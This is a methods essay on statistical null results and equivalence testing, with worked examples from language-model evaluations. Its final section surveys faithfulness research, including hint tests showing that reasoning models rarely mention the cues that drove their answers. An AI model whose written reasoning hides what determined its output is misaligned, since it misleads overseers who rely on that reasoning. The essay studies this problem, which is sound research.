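All five results are on the borderline of significance, but the last one favors the null hypothesis by 29 to 1. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957, but Jeffreys had derived it by 1935 and kept returning to it, as Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) show in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*. With enough data, it occurs for any p-value above zero and, under mild conditions, any fixed prior.

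With a million questions, the SE is 0.05 points. If the true effect is zero, an estimate of 0.10 is about two SEs from zero, which is a little unlucky. If the true effect could be anything up to 10 or 20 points, an estimate this close to zero would be far stranger. Jeffreys's rule was to "adopt the less remarkable coincidence", which here favors a true effect of zero.

Wagenmakers and Ly also repeat an argument by the statistician Jack Good that needs no prior. Suppose someone suspects that a coin lands heads 57% of the time. In 16,700 tosses it lands heads 8,517 times, or 51%, and p is just below 0.01. The result counts as significant evidence against a fair coin, but 51% is much closer to 50% than to 57%, so the data favor a fair coin over one that lands heads 57% of the time.

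The 29 to 1 ratio in favor of the null comes from comparing an effect of zero with effects that are typically around 10 points. If the alternative were an effect of exactly 0.10 points, the ratio would be almost 7 to 1 against the null. Neither ratio establishes that the effect is zero. The 95% interval, from just above 0 to 0.2 points, describes the result better.

Patra and Jha's reading-app trials also show how the prior determines the sample size at which the Bayes factor starts to favor zero. Both trials had a p-value of 0.034. With τ = 0.5 standard deviations, the trial with 100 pupils per group favors a non-zero effect by 2.2 to 1, while the one with 10,000 per group favors zero by 3.7 to 1. At this p-value, the change occurs at 173 pupils per group if τ is 1, at 693 if it is 0.5 and at 4,283 if it is 0.2.

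#### Is the exact zero to blame?

Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, argues that the paradox is a conflict between statistical and practical significance. Researchers use an exact zero to represent a small range of acceptable values, and the difference between the two begins to matter in a large enough sample. Wagenmakers and Ly disagree that the exact zero is essential, and show that the paradox arises whenever the null hypothesis concentrates its probability closer to zero than the alternative does. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) similarly notes that spreading the null over a small interval makes no material difference.

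Wagenmakers and Ly are right about the mathematics, but Wijayatunga's diagnosis is more useful to someone choosing a prompt. If a test on a million questions gives an estimate of 0.10 points, and the smallest effect the researcher cares about is 5 points, there is nothing to resolve, because the effect is probably not zero but is certainly too small to matter.

#### Very wide and very narrow priors

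As a prior spreads its probability evenly over an ever wider range of possible effects, the support for the null hypothesis grows without limit, whatever the data. The statistician Maurice Bartlett called this result a "silly answer" in 1957. A researcher therefore can't express ignorance by making the prior as wide as possible.

Bartlett suggested narrowing the prior in proportion to 1/√n, reasoning that people who plan large studies expect small effects. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the null hypothesis could then never gain convincing support. If τ were always 2.8 SEs, for example, BF01 could not exceed 3, however large the study. They add that researchers collect large samples for many other reasons, such as having the money or being able to recruit people online. An equivalence margin set at the study's minimum detectable effect has a similar flaw because in both cases the sample size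 determines which effects the researcher is testing.

### The region of practical equivalence

All the Bayes factors so far use a point null, an effect of exactly zero. To support the claim that an effect is too small to matter, researchers replace the point with the range inside the margin, here −5 to +5 points, called the region of practical equivalence (ROPE). Bayesian methods use the ROPE in two main ways.

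One method compares the 95% highest density interval (HDI), the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, with the region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the range of effects considered negligible. If the HDI lies entirely inside the ROPE, the researcher accepts that the effect is negligible. If it lies entirely outside, the researcher rejects that claim. Otherwise, the researcher makes no decision.

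With τ = 10, the HDI in series A runs from −3.0 to +10.1 at 200 questions, which leaves the result undecided, and from −2.4 to +4.4 at 800, which is inside the ROPE. In series B, the result is still undecided at 3,200 questions, where the HDI runs from +2.2 to +5.7. These intervals are close to the ordinary 95% intervals because the prior is much wider than the sampling error. As Gronau and colleagues note, this method can't provide evidence for an effect of exactly zero, because its continuous prior gives zero probability to any single value.

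The second method is an interval-null Bayes factor, which compares all the effects inside the range with all those outside it. The calculation uses the same posterior:

interval-null BF01 = (odds after the data that the effect is inside) / (odds before the data)

*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) notes that researchers have treated the two methods as distinct. The HDI rule uses only the posterior, while the Bayes factor measures how far the data have shifted the odds. A prior with τ = 10 gives a 38% probability to effects within 5 points of zero, or odds of 0.62. In series A at 200 questions, this probability rises to 66%, or odds of 1.96. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two odds, 3.2.

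| Questions (n) | Series A: point null | Series A: interval null | Series B: point null | Series B: interval null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 800 | 4.9 | 150 | 0.48 | 4.6 |
| 3,200 | 9.7 | about 10 million | about 1/2,300 | 12 |

At 3,200 questions, the two Bayes factors for series B point in opposite directions because an effect of about 4 points is clearly not zero but is probably below 5. In series A, support for the interval null grows extremely fast because the alternative no longer includes effects close to zero.

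The entry of 3.2 in series A is more troubling because, by the usual threshold, it is moderate evidence that the effect is negligible, even though the estimate is +4 and the 95% interval reaches +10.9. In series B at 3,200 questions, the interval-null Bayes factor passes even the stricter threshold of 10, but the equivalence test (TOST) fails (p = 0.13).

### Which method is best?

Linde and colleagues compared TOST, the HDI rule and the interval-null Bayes factor in a study that first appeared in 2021. Their summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, *Preprint: Decisions About Equivalence*, describes two groups of 50, 100, 250 or 500 people, with true differences from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations and equivalence margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They used three prior widths for the Bayesian methods and thresholds of 3 and 10 for the Bayes factor.

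In the smaller samples, TOST and the HDI rule never found equivalence, even when the true difference was zero. The Bayes factor often did, but it also produced more false findings of equivalence. The published version of *Decisions about equivalence* (Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that TOST and the HDI rule generally need more than 250 people per group to be useful with margins of about 0.2 or 0.3. It recommends relying more on the Bayes factor, especially when samples are small.

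TOST failed because its 90% interval was too wide to fit inside the margin. The interval is still too wide with 500 people per group and a margin of 0.1.

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the Bayes factor did better only because its thresholds were more lenient. They adjusted the Bayesian methods to have the same maximum rate of false equivalence claims, then repeated the simulation with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios. They also added a frequentist test that is more powerful than TOST in small samples. Once the error rates matched, this test, the HDI rule and the Bayes factor found equivalence almost equally often in every scenario, and the width of the prior made no visible difference.

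Holding false claims to 5% required Bayes factor thresholds between 4.0 and 196.2, depending on the scenario. Campbell and Gustafson note that, with the usual thresholds of 3 and 10, Linde and colleagues' results included false positive rates above 60% when the margin was 0.1.

These methods agree because, for a given sample size and amount of noise, each amounts to checking whether the estimate is close enough to zero. They differ only in how close it has to be. The next table shows this for the invented experiment with 800 questions, a margin of 5 points and τ = 10.

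| Rule for claiming equivalence | Estimate must be within | Claims if the true effect is 0 | Claims if the true effect is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-null Bayes factor above 3 | 4.5 points | 99% | 38% |
| Interval-null Bayes factor above 10 | 3.2 points | 93% | 16% |
| TOST | 2.1 points | 76% | 5% |
| 95% HDI inside the ROPE | 1.6 points | 65% | 3% |

Raising the Bayes factor threshold to about 35, or using a 91% HDI, would make all three methods agree with TOST.

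TOST's lower power matters in very small samples. With 200 questions it can never pass, but the more powerful frequentist test would pass whenever the estimate was within about 0.6 points of zero. That would happen 13% of the time if the true effect were zero and 5% of the time if it were 5 points, so a pass would be weak evidence of equivalence.

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024) replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that the calibrated comparison has little bearing on how people use these methods. They accept that the Bayes factor had higher power and a higher error rate, but they had compared the methods at their typical thresholds.

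That is a fair description of practice, since hardly anyone uses a Bayes factor threshold of 35. The original simulation shows that researchers who follow the usual conventions will find equivalence more often with a Bayes factor, both rightly and wrongly. But the recommendation to use the Bayes factor for small samples seems to require that it makes better use of a small sample, which the simulation doesn't establish. Campbell and Gustafson show that most of the apparent advantage comes from the choice of threshold.

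Their reply doesn't show that 5% is the right error rate, and they don't claim that it does. The separate justification for a Bayes factor is that, with the right threshold, it minimizes the average harm from mistakes, provided the prior matches the actual distribution of true effects. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the right threshold for claiming equivalence is the harm of a false claim divided by the harm of missing a true equivalence. A threshold of 3 is right if the false claim is three times as bad. By the same reasoning, using TOST with 800 questions amounts to treating the false claim as about 35 times as bad. That looks excessive for a choice between two prompts, but it might be reasonable for a generic drug.

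Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, raise a different objection to the Bayes factor. Linde and colleagues had counted "undecided" and "not equivalent" as the same outcome. When Göppert and colleagues separated the two and reran the simulations, they found that the interval-null Bayes factor is biased toward equivalence, and that symmetric thresholds, such as 3 and 1/3, don't remove the bias. They reach the same conclusion in *Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support* (2024) and suggest that the HDI rule, or the same rule with a confidence interval, may be preferable.

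The invented experiment has this bias too. If the true effect is exactly 5 points and the researcher asks 800 questions, the Bayes factor is above 3 in 38% of studies and below 1/3 in only 15%. As in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, this happens because the alternative includes many effects far above 5 points, which make an estimate of 5 unlikely. The Bayes factor therefore tends to favor a negligible effect when the true effect is on the margin.

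## Null results produced by the measurement

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors take the estimate and its standard error (SE) as given. If the scoring shrinks every difference, or the analysis understates the SE, a real effect can produce a narrow interval around zero. Asking more questions then narrows the interval without correcting either problem.

### Scoring errors

In the invented experiment, software checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose it detects 80% of real mentions (its sensitivity) and correctly finds no mention in 90% of the texts that have none (its specificity). If the true rate of mentions is 30% under the ordinary prompt, the software reports 31%, with 24 points from real mentions and 7 from false alarms. If the new prompt raises the true rate to 35%, the software reports 34.5%, so the measured effect is 3.5 points when the true effect is 5.

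*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula:

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

When the researcher subtracts one measured rate from another, the last term cancels, leaving the true difference multiplied by the factor in the first bracket. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for perfect scoring, 0 for guessing and 0.7 here.

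This makes an equivalence test pass far too often. With 3,200 questions and a margin of 5 points, the test passes if the estimate is within about 3.5 points of zero. If the true effect is 5 points, the test should pass at most 5% of the time. But with this software, the estimates of that effect average 3.5 points, so the test passes about half the time if the standard error is still 0.9. With 12,800 questions, it passes about 96% of the time.

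The remedy is to divide the estimate and its SE by J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the equivalent correction for a single rate, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. At 800 questions, series A passed the equivalence test with a 90% interval ending at +3.9. Dividing by 0.7 moves that end to +5.6, and the series no longer passes. The interval should be wider still, because the researcher has to estimate J from a sample of human-labeled texts.

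Language models used as judges can have a much lower J. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to math and biology questions. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. At a J of 0.09, a 5-point difference shrinks to less than half a point.

A single factor applies only if the judge makes the same errors on both sides of the comparison. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval far from zero. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points. A method that used separate labeled samples for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by too much, at 14.9 points. In the invented experiment, the researcher should therefore label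 some reasoning from each prompt, since a new prompt may change how the model words a mention.

Simple parsing rules can shrink effects too. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier yes-or-no verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. The first parser recognized "no" more readily than "yes". Replacing it with one that treated both answers alike raised the estimated effect in the same data from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations.

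### Floors and ceilings

If the model already mentions the hint on 98% of questions, no prompt can add more than 2 points, so a 5-point gain is impossible. Similarly, a large reduction is impossible when the rate starts near zero. Scores near either limit also vary little, which makes the interval narrow.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) contains an extreme case. It measured how well a model's predictions distinguish sentences in its training data from two kinds of control sentence. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the choice of controls changed the AUROC by 0.11. In one with 13 billion, the AUROC was 1.000 with both kinds, so the difference was zero and its interval shrank to a single point. The paper correctly calls this a ceiling rather than concluding that the choice of controls had stopped mattering.

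An equivalence test can't show whether scores are close only because the task has a ceiling. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), all 28 pairs of models that scored near the top passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that their scores on this task are close, but harder tasks might still separate them.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classifies nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks as saturated, meaning that the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achieved. The paper uses "stagnation" for top models that are indistinguishable but not near a ceiling, which noise or an insensitive benchmark could also cause. The saturation figure depends on the cautious assumption that a benchmark of n questions should be treated as if it had only √n,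 so 10,000 questions count as 100. Using the full number leaves the ranking of benchmarks much the same but moves more than 80% of them into a different category of saturation.

Equal scores can hide real differences in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used questions that the three best older models had all answered correctly. A judge compared pairs of solutions, one from an older model and one correct solution from a newer model. The researchers used these comparisons to predict the newer models' ability on harder questions. The predictions had a squared error 5.3 times smaller than assuming that every newer model matched the average older one. In math and science, however, the method did no better than that assumption in four of ten periods. Writing harder questions is more dependable when researchers can do it.

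### Manipulations that did not manipulate

An experiment can also fail to deliver its treatment. If a bug strips the new instructions from the prompt, the true difference between the two conditions is zero, and no statistical test can show that anything went wrong. A manipulation check measures whether the treatment changed what it was supposed to change.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026) used a prompt prefix meant to make models speak more protectively. The prefix worked in the pilot, but in the main experiment, which crossed two models with two languages, the models used 0.74, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.17 times as much protective vocabulary as they did without it. Checking a treatment only in the pilot is therefore not enough. A check can also show that a treatment never worked. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) found that a first attempt to destroy the links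 between variables had left them all intact.

*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) studies models that predict how arousing people find a sound. Zhang and Yao edited recordings in three ways to see whether the predictions would change. One edit failed to alter the acoustic property it targeted, so they report it as a failed manipulation instead of a null effect.

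### Effects that cancel

Suppose a prompt raises accuracy by 20 points on half the questions and lowers it by 20 points on the other half. The average effect is zero, and a larger sample will estimate that zero more precisely. It would still be wrong to conclude that the prompt has no effect.

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the popular idea that models do better when threatened or offered tips. The study compared a baseline with eight other prompts, including a promise of a trillion dollars and a threat to kick a puppy. Five models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) each answered 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 100 engineering questions (MMLU-Pro) 25 times per prompt.

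Most of the average differences were small. Each benchmark had 40 comparisons with the baseline, so a 5% threshold would produce about 2 significant results by chance on each. There were 5 on the science questions and 10 on the engineering questions. But a story about a mother with cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by almost 10 points, and an email threatening to shut the model down lowered both Gemini models' scores because they responded to the email instead of the question.

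The data therefore support a null claim about threats and tips as a general technique, since these prompts did not reliably improve accuracy across models. The data don't show that the prompts never change a model's average score, or that all the remaining effects are negligible. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on the science questions, "This is very important to my career!" made a difference of 4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.5, which excludes zero and includes 5.

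Accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues conclude that prompts can matter a lot for individual questions, but unpredictably. Some of this variation is probably noise. With 25 answers per prompt, the standard error (SE) of the difference on one question can reach 14 points, so a 36-point swing may be only about 2.5 SEs. The science questions alone allow 7,920 such differences (198 questions, eight prompts and five models), and the largest of so many will overstate the true effect.

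Collecting new answers to the questions with the largest swings would help show which swings are real. Researchers can also estimate the spread of the true effects by subtracting the variance due to noise from the total variance. If differences on single questions had a standard deviation of 20 points and noise alone had a standard deviation of 14, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 14 (400 − 196 = 204, and √204 ≈ 14).

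The same question applies to series A, whose final estimate of half a point came from 408 questions that gained a mention and 392 that lost one. The researcher could run the ordinary prompt twice to check whether the new prompt caused any of those changes. If a quarter of the questions also change between those two runs, random variation is enough to explain the changes in series A. If only a tenth change, the new prompt is altering many answers in both directions.

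Averaging over conditions can hide effects as well. Temkit's overall bias score of −0.054 combines −0.113 after mostly "no" verdicts, −0.101 after a balanced history and +0.053 after mostly "yes" verdicts. (It is unclear which way the models moved, because the paper's formula and its text give the minus sign opposite meanings.)

### Later questions that differ from earlier ones

An estimate can also fall because the effect is smaller in the later data. Zhang and Yao trained models on one collection of sounds and tested them on another. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.59 across 36 pairs of music collections and 0.05 across 36 pairs that combined music with environmental sound. Someone who tested the music pairs first and then added the others would have seen the average fall from 0.59 to 0.32. The 0.32 average describes neither kind of pair, and the fall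 does not mean the result for music was a fluke.

Comparing the batches directly tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The SE of the difference between two independent batches is the square root of the sum of their squared SEs. In series A, the first 50 questions averaged +12 and the other 3,150 averaged +0.3, a difference of 11.7 points with an SE of 7.1 (z = 1.6, p about 0.10). Chance could explain this difference, but the check is weak because the first batch is so small that the minimum detectable difference is 20 points.

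It is better to prevent the problem by shuffling the questions before the study starts. Alternating the two prompts also stops a model update from affecting one more than the other. If researchers suspect an update, they can repeat some early questions at the end.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) checked for drift over time across 320 requests sent to two language models within about eight minutes. No measured quantity had a correlation with request order larger than 0.057 in either direction, about what chance would produce with 320 data points.

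### Repeated answers are not new questions

Suppose the 3,200 scores in series A came from only 200 questions, each asked 16 times with both prompts. A question that gains a mention once is more likely to gain one again, so the repeats partly duplicate each other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this overlap as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between questions rather than between repeats of the same question.

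With m scores per question, the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would carry the same information, is

effective sample size = total scores / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.3, this is 3,200 / (1 + 15 × 0.3), or about 580. The SE rises from 0.9 to 2.1 points. The estimate stays at +0.5, but the conclusion depends on the ICC:

| ICC | Effective sample size | SE | 90% interval | Passes ±2 points? | Passes ±5 points? |
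|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 0.9 | −1.0 to +2.0 | Yes, barely | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1,280 | 1.4 | −1.8 to +2.8 | No | Yes |
| 0.3 | 580 | 2.1 | −2.9 to +3.9 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 | −5.3 to +6.3 | No | No |

If the researcher wants to generalize to other questions, more repeats soon stop helping. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by the ICC. With these 200 questions and an ICC of 0.3, it stays below 670 even with a million answers per question. If the researcher cares only about these 200 questions, more repeats keep improving the estimate.

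In Temkit's study, 12 models judged 63 items under various conversation histories, producing 8,387 bias scores. The ICC for items was only 0.066, but each item had about 133 scores, so Temkit put the effective sample size at about 870. For content moderation, a test that treated the scores as independent gave a corrected p-value below 0.0000001, but an interval that accounted for the shared items included zero (−0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations).

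The effective sample size may be even lower than 870. Temkit adjusted for items because their ICC was larger than the 0.026 for models, but the adjustment also depends on group size, and each model had about 700 scores. By the same formula, the dependence within models alone reduces the effective sample size to about 440, which is the relevant figure if the conclusion is meant to extend beyond these 12 models.

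In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) calls the mistake of counting dependent observations as independent "pseudoreplication" and recommends choosing the unit of analysis in advance. The simplest solution is to average the scores for each question and analyze the averages. In series A, analyzing the 200 averages would give the same SE of 2.1.

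Clustered standard errors achieve the same thing without averaging first, by allowing for correlation between scores from the same question. Temkit used another option, a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole items at random, with all their scores, and records how much the result varies. Lin warns that conventional clustered errors are unreliable with few clusters, and asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the ICC.

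For each prompt and model, the Wharton tests had 4,950 answers to only 198 science questions. The published interval implies a standard error of 1.3 points. Independent answers would give at most 1.0, so the analysis probably accounted for some of the dependence between answers to the same question.

### Positive controls

A positive control tests the whole apparatus on an effect that researchers know is there. In the invented experiment, the researcher could insert mentions of the hint into 5% of the texts that lack one and run the scoring software again. If the measured rate rises by 3.5 points instead of 5, the researcher has found the scoring error described above. Ferrara's introspection study had such a control, a model trained to report changes to its own activations.

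Zhang and Yao ran positive controls before they looked for links between music and bodily responses. In one set of brain recordings, a well-known difference between the back and the front of the head appeared in all 31 listeners. Of the skin recordings from 94 people, none passed both controls, so they withdrew that analysis instead of reporting a null result.

An analysis can pass a control and still lack the power to detect a smaller effect. In the brain recordings, a control run on each listener separately succeeded in 29 of 31. But each listener had rated only about 30 pieces of music, and simulations showed that the analysis would detect a true correlation of 0.4 only about one time in ten. Zhang and Yao therefore don't treat their null result for single listeners as evidence that there is no effect. Ideally, the effect planted in a control should be as small as the smallest effect of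 interest.

A control can also fail to produce the effect that the test is supposed to detect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined internal features of small language models that seem to represent particular concepts. As a control, the researchers removed a direction in the model's activity, which should have damaged its predictions of the concept most. Across four combinations of model and layer, the test detected the expected damage in 100%, 79%, 55% and 7% of cases. In the combination with the 7% rate, however, the removal damaged predictions of the concept less than other predictions for 93% of the features. Because the control had not produced the intended effect, the low detection rate there is weak evidence about the test.

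### An audit of a null result

Panossian's study shows how much an audit can establish without a positive control. Panossian tested whether two language models write more similar programs from a psychological theory when the theory is presented as labeled instructions instead of connected prose. The 320 requests formed 16 randomized blocks, and Panossian treats the sample size as 16. The plan required checking that the run was valid before judging the hypotheses, because corrupted data can look just like a null result.

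For the first hypothesis, Panossian analyzed the distance between programs both as raw values and as ranks. The instructions reduced this distance by 0.031 on the raw scale (p = 0.40) and increased it by 0.038 on the rank scale (p = 0.85, one-sided). The plan had required a reduction of at least 0.15.

After seeing these results, Panossian checked whether the apparatus could have produced them. The formula had not divided by numbers close to zero, which was one possible cause. Another was a floor effect, in which programs never respond to the inputs under study. Many programs did fail to respond, but mostly for one of the five theories, and no theory failed in every check. Panossian notes that the study had no positive control, so ruling out these two faults doesn't show that it could have detected an effect of the required size.

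The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.12 on the raw scale and 0.04 on the rank scale, so the one-sided 95% upper limits on the reduction are roughly 0.23 and 0.02. The rank analysis excludes a reduction of 0.15, but the raw analysis does not. Panossian points out that ranking may compress the differences, which would make a reduction of 0.15 harder to reach on the rank scale. The first hypothesis therefore failed its planned test, but an effect of the planned size remains possible.

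## Faithfulness studies of language models

In research on faithfulness, a null result may be the main finding, whereas in most experiments it means that the idea under test did not work out. If researchers change a step in a model's written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the answer may never have depended on that step, and the reasoning may have misled anyone who relied on it. Researchers may therefore be tempted to read "no significant change" as "no dependence", even when the sample is very small.

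### How researchers test faithfulness

All of these tests change something and check whether the output changes accordingly. In a hint test, like the invented experiment, researchers add a suggestion to the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note saying that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the expert, its reasoning omits something that determined the answer. Earlier work cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that when reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time.

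Other researchers edit the model's reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step or planting a mistake, and then have the model finish. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* points out that these edits test different things. Deleting steps shows whether the model needs its reasoning, while planting a mistake shows whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may still follow a planted mistake to a wrong answer.

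Researchers can also edit part of the input, such as a number in a problem or a name in code, and check whether the output changes to match.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of a model's reasoning was enough to change its decisions, so the raw share of changed answers greatly overstated how much the model relied on the content. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler text still showed a modest but statistically reliable dependence on content. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting a changed answer only if it is the particular new answer that the edit should lead to.

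No test measures faithfulness directly, because nobody has an independent record of how the model reached its answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the existing measures as proxies. A null result on one of them shows, at best, that changing one thing in one way did not affect the output.

### Names in decompiled code

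Asjad's study of decompiled code tests whether a language model's output depends on its input. Compiled programs often lose their variable names. When the decompiler Ghidra turns a compiled program back into readable code, it makes up names such as iVar1 and param_1, where iVar marks a signed integer and param_ marks a function argument. Claude Sonnet 5 then rewrites the code with descriptive names such as "count" or "total". The model might work these out from the code or recall them from similar functions in its training data, and the names look equally convincing either way.

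Asjad used an automatic similarity measure to score how close each name's meaning was to that of the original name. The chance level is the score the model's names get when matched with the wrong functions. Acceptable synonyms of the original names score only 0.17 to 0.20 above chance, so the useful range of the scale is narrow. Sonnet's names scored 0.110 above chance on 25 textbook functions and 0.072 above chance on 20 new functions. To rule out memorization, Asjad wrote the new functions after fixing the analysis plan.

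The model received each function in three versions:

- **Intact:** Ghidra's output as it stood.
- **Renamed:** Ghidra's names swapped consistently, so that iVar1 might become param_1 everywhere. The prefixes no longer mean anything, but a reader can still follow each variable through the code.
- **Scrambled:** a random name at every occurrence, so that a loop might test one variable and increment another.

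The drop in score from intact to renamed measures what the type prefixes contribute. The drop from renamed to scrambled measures what the links between variables (the dataflow) contribute.

The consistent renaming is the failed first attempt mentioned earlier. Asjad had written a full draft based on it before a manipulation check revealed the error. The random scrambling that replaced it left about 28% of the links, close to what chance would leave.

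#### How the type-prefix effect shrank

Asjad began with five functions of each kind, then extended the study to 12 and finally to all of them. The paper gives minimum detectable effects for the other contrasts but not for the type prefixes alone, so those in the last column below are 2.8 times the standard error (SE) implied by each interval.

| Functions | n | Type-prefix effect | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
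|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 5 | +0.060 | +0.007 to +0.132 | 0.09 |
| Textbook | 12 | +0.054 | +0.007 to +0.103 | 0.07 |
| Textbook | 25 | −0.005 | −0.052 to +0.039 | 0.07 |
| New | 5 | +0.049 | +0.014 to +0.084 | 0.05 |
| New | 12 | +0.031 | +0.005 to +0.056 | 0.04 |
| New | 20 | +0.019 | −0.004 to +0.042 | 0.03 |

With 12 functions, both effects were significant, with p-values of 0.021 for the textbook functions and 0.034 for the new ones. With all the functions, the p-values were 0.65 and 0.123.

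The original plan could not have produced a significant result. It required p below 0.05 on a signed-rank test of five functions, which uses the direction and rank order of the differences. The most extreme outcome, in which all five differences point the same way, happens by chance 2 times in 32, so p can never be lower than 0.0625. Asjad reports this defect and gives it as the reason for the extensions.

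Even so, both intervals at n = 5 exclude zero. They are too narrow because Asjad calculated them by resampling, which understates uncertainty with only five values. Conventional t-intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide, and both would include zero.

The small pilot also led Asjad to underestimate the noise. Based on the spread among the first five textbook functions, Asjad projected that a test on 12 functions could detect a combined effect as small as 0.065 from removing both the prefixes and the links. The smallest detectable effect with 12 functions was actually 0.133, larger than the 0.101 with five, because the added functions varied more.

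#### Are the effects gone?

Asjad concludes that "both are gone, not merely unconfirmed". This is reasonable for the textbook functions, where the final interval excludes both earlier estimates. It is too strong for the new functions, where the final interval excludes the first estimate of +0.049 but still contains the +0.031 estimate from 12 functions.

The added functions are more informative than the running averages. Asjad does not report their averages, but they follow from the rounded means if every function has equal weight:

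- **Textbook functions 13–25:** (25 × −0.005 − 12 × 0.054) / 13, or about −0.06
- **New functions 13–20:** (20 × 0.019 − 12 × 0.031) / 8, or about 0

The textbook result is odd because, taken literally, it means that Ghidra's type prefixes improved the model's names in the first 12 functions and made them worse in the later ones. The two batches differ by about 0.11, or roughly two and a half standard errors. That could be chance, especially since this comparison only looks interesting because the estimate fell so far. The later functions may also be of a different kind, in which case the average of −0.005 doesn't describe either group.

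The last eight new functions average about zero, which weakly supports Asjad's verdict. The standard error is about 0.02, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.04 to +0.04 and contains +0.031 as well as zero. All 20 functions together rule out an effect larger than about 0.038. The model's names beat chance by 0.072 on these functions, so the type prefixes could still account for about half of what it recovers. Detecting an effect of 0.02 with 80% power would take about 54 functions.

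Some shrinkage was likely even if the two effects were real. Asjad noticed them among six contrasts because they were significant at n = 12, and neither would remain significant after correcting for six tests.

The strongest evidence for Asjad's view comes from a different comparison, scrambling, which removes the type prefixes as well as the links. On the new functions, scrambling changed the score by only −0.001, with an interval from −0.034 to +0.030. If the prefixes contributed +0.019, scrambling the already renamed code must have improved the names by about 0.020. Consistent but misleading names may do more harm than obvious nonsense, but a simpler explanation is that both figures are mostly noise. The effect on new functions is therefore probably small, though the data do not show that it is gone.

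#### A second model and a second run

Asjad repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same inputs. The type-prefix effect was −0.026 on textbook functions (−0.085 to +0.034) and +0.009 on new ones (−0.033 to +0.062). None of the twelve contrasts across the two models and two sets of functions was significant.

This is less evidence than it sounds, because four of the twelve contrasts are sums of two others and both models worked on the same 45 functions. Gemini's interval for the new functions contains zero, but it also contains all three of Sonnet's estimates. Asjad says the replication supports the verdict without making it more precise.

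Asjad also reran part of the first experiment from the same inputs after the original results for the new functions were accidentally lost. The verdict on every planned hypothesis stayed the same, but with 12 functions the minimum detectable effect for removing both kinds of information rose from 0.039 to 0.056. Asjad therefore claims only the larger figure and says the study cannot detect contributions below it.

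The caution is sensible, but a minimum detectable effect is not an upper limit, as *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, notes about its own null results. Using it as one here also makes the result look weaker than it is. A contribution of 0.056 would be more than three-quarters of what Sonnet recovers on new functions, but the data from all 20 exclude contributions above about 0.03, which is less than half of what Sonnet recovers.

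A tighter bound would still not prove that the names came from memory. Scrambling leaves the arithmetic, comparisons and loop structure intact, so a model could guess "count" from a variable that goes up by one each time. Asjad acknowledges this and proposes a test that would change the operations but keep the names.

### Scoring only correct answers

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied how leaving out the questions a model got wrong affects its faithfulness score. The early estimate of this effect was not significant, but it held up.

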